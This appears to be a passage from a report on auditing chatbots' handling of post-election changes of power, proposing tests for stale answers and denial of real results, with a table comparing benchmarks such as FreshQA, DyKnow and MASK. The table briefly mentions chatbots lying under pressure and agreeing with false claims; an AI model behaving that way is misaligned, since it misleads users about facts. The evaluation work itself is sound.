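The midterms gave auditors a chance to test how chatbots report new winners. IFPG planned questions about who had won, legal disputes and the final results, and expected to publish them in November. As of early December, neither IFPG nor anyone else seems to have published findings from such a test.

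The weeks after an election are useful for such a test because the winner has not yet taken office. Hoyer's term as representative for Maryland's 5th district runs until 3 January 2027, so a chatbot asked in December 2026 who holds the seat should name him rather than the winner of the November election. From 3 January, Hoyer is a stale answer. An auditor could ask who won the election and who holds the seat, both before and after that date.

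The auditor could also test for denial by stating the true result and asking the chatbot to confirm it. This would fill a large gap, because none of the tests below scores whether a chatbot denies a real change of power.

| Test | Counts stale answers separately | Separates gap from conflict | Tests for denial | Tests for endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TempLAMA | No | No, every question has a date | No | No |
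| FreshQA | No | No | No | No, only acceptance of false premises |
| DyKnow | Yes | No | No | No |
| EvolveBench, by Zhu and colleagues | Only in part of the error analysis | No | No | No |
| ExAnte, by Liu and colleagues | No, it looks for answers that are too new | Excludes gaps first, but does not test for conflict | No | No |
| LLMLagBench | No | No, it estimates when knowledge ends | No | No |
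| Hossain and colleagues | Yes | Yes, with some cases left over | No | No |
| MASK | No | No | No | No, it tests for lying under pressure |
| EBU and BBC | Only as examples | No | No | No |
| ISD, by de la Fuente and colleagues | Yes | No | No | Partly, as agreement with a false claim in a single reply |
| IFPG, reported by Gardner | No | No | No | No |
| *Washington Post*, by Schaul and Duncan | Only as examples | No | No | No |
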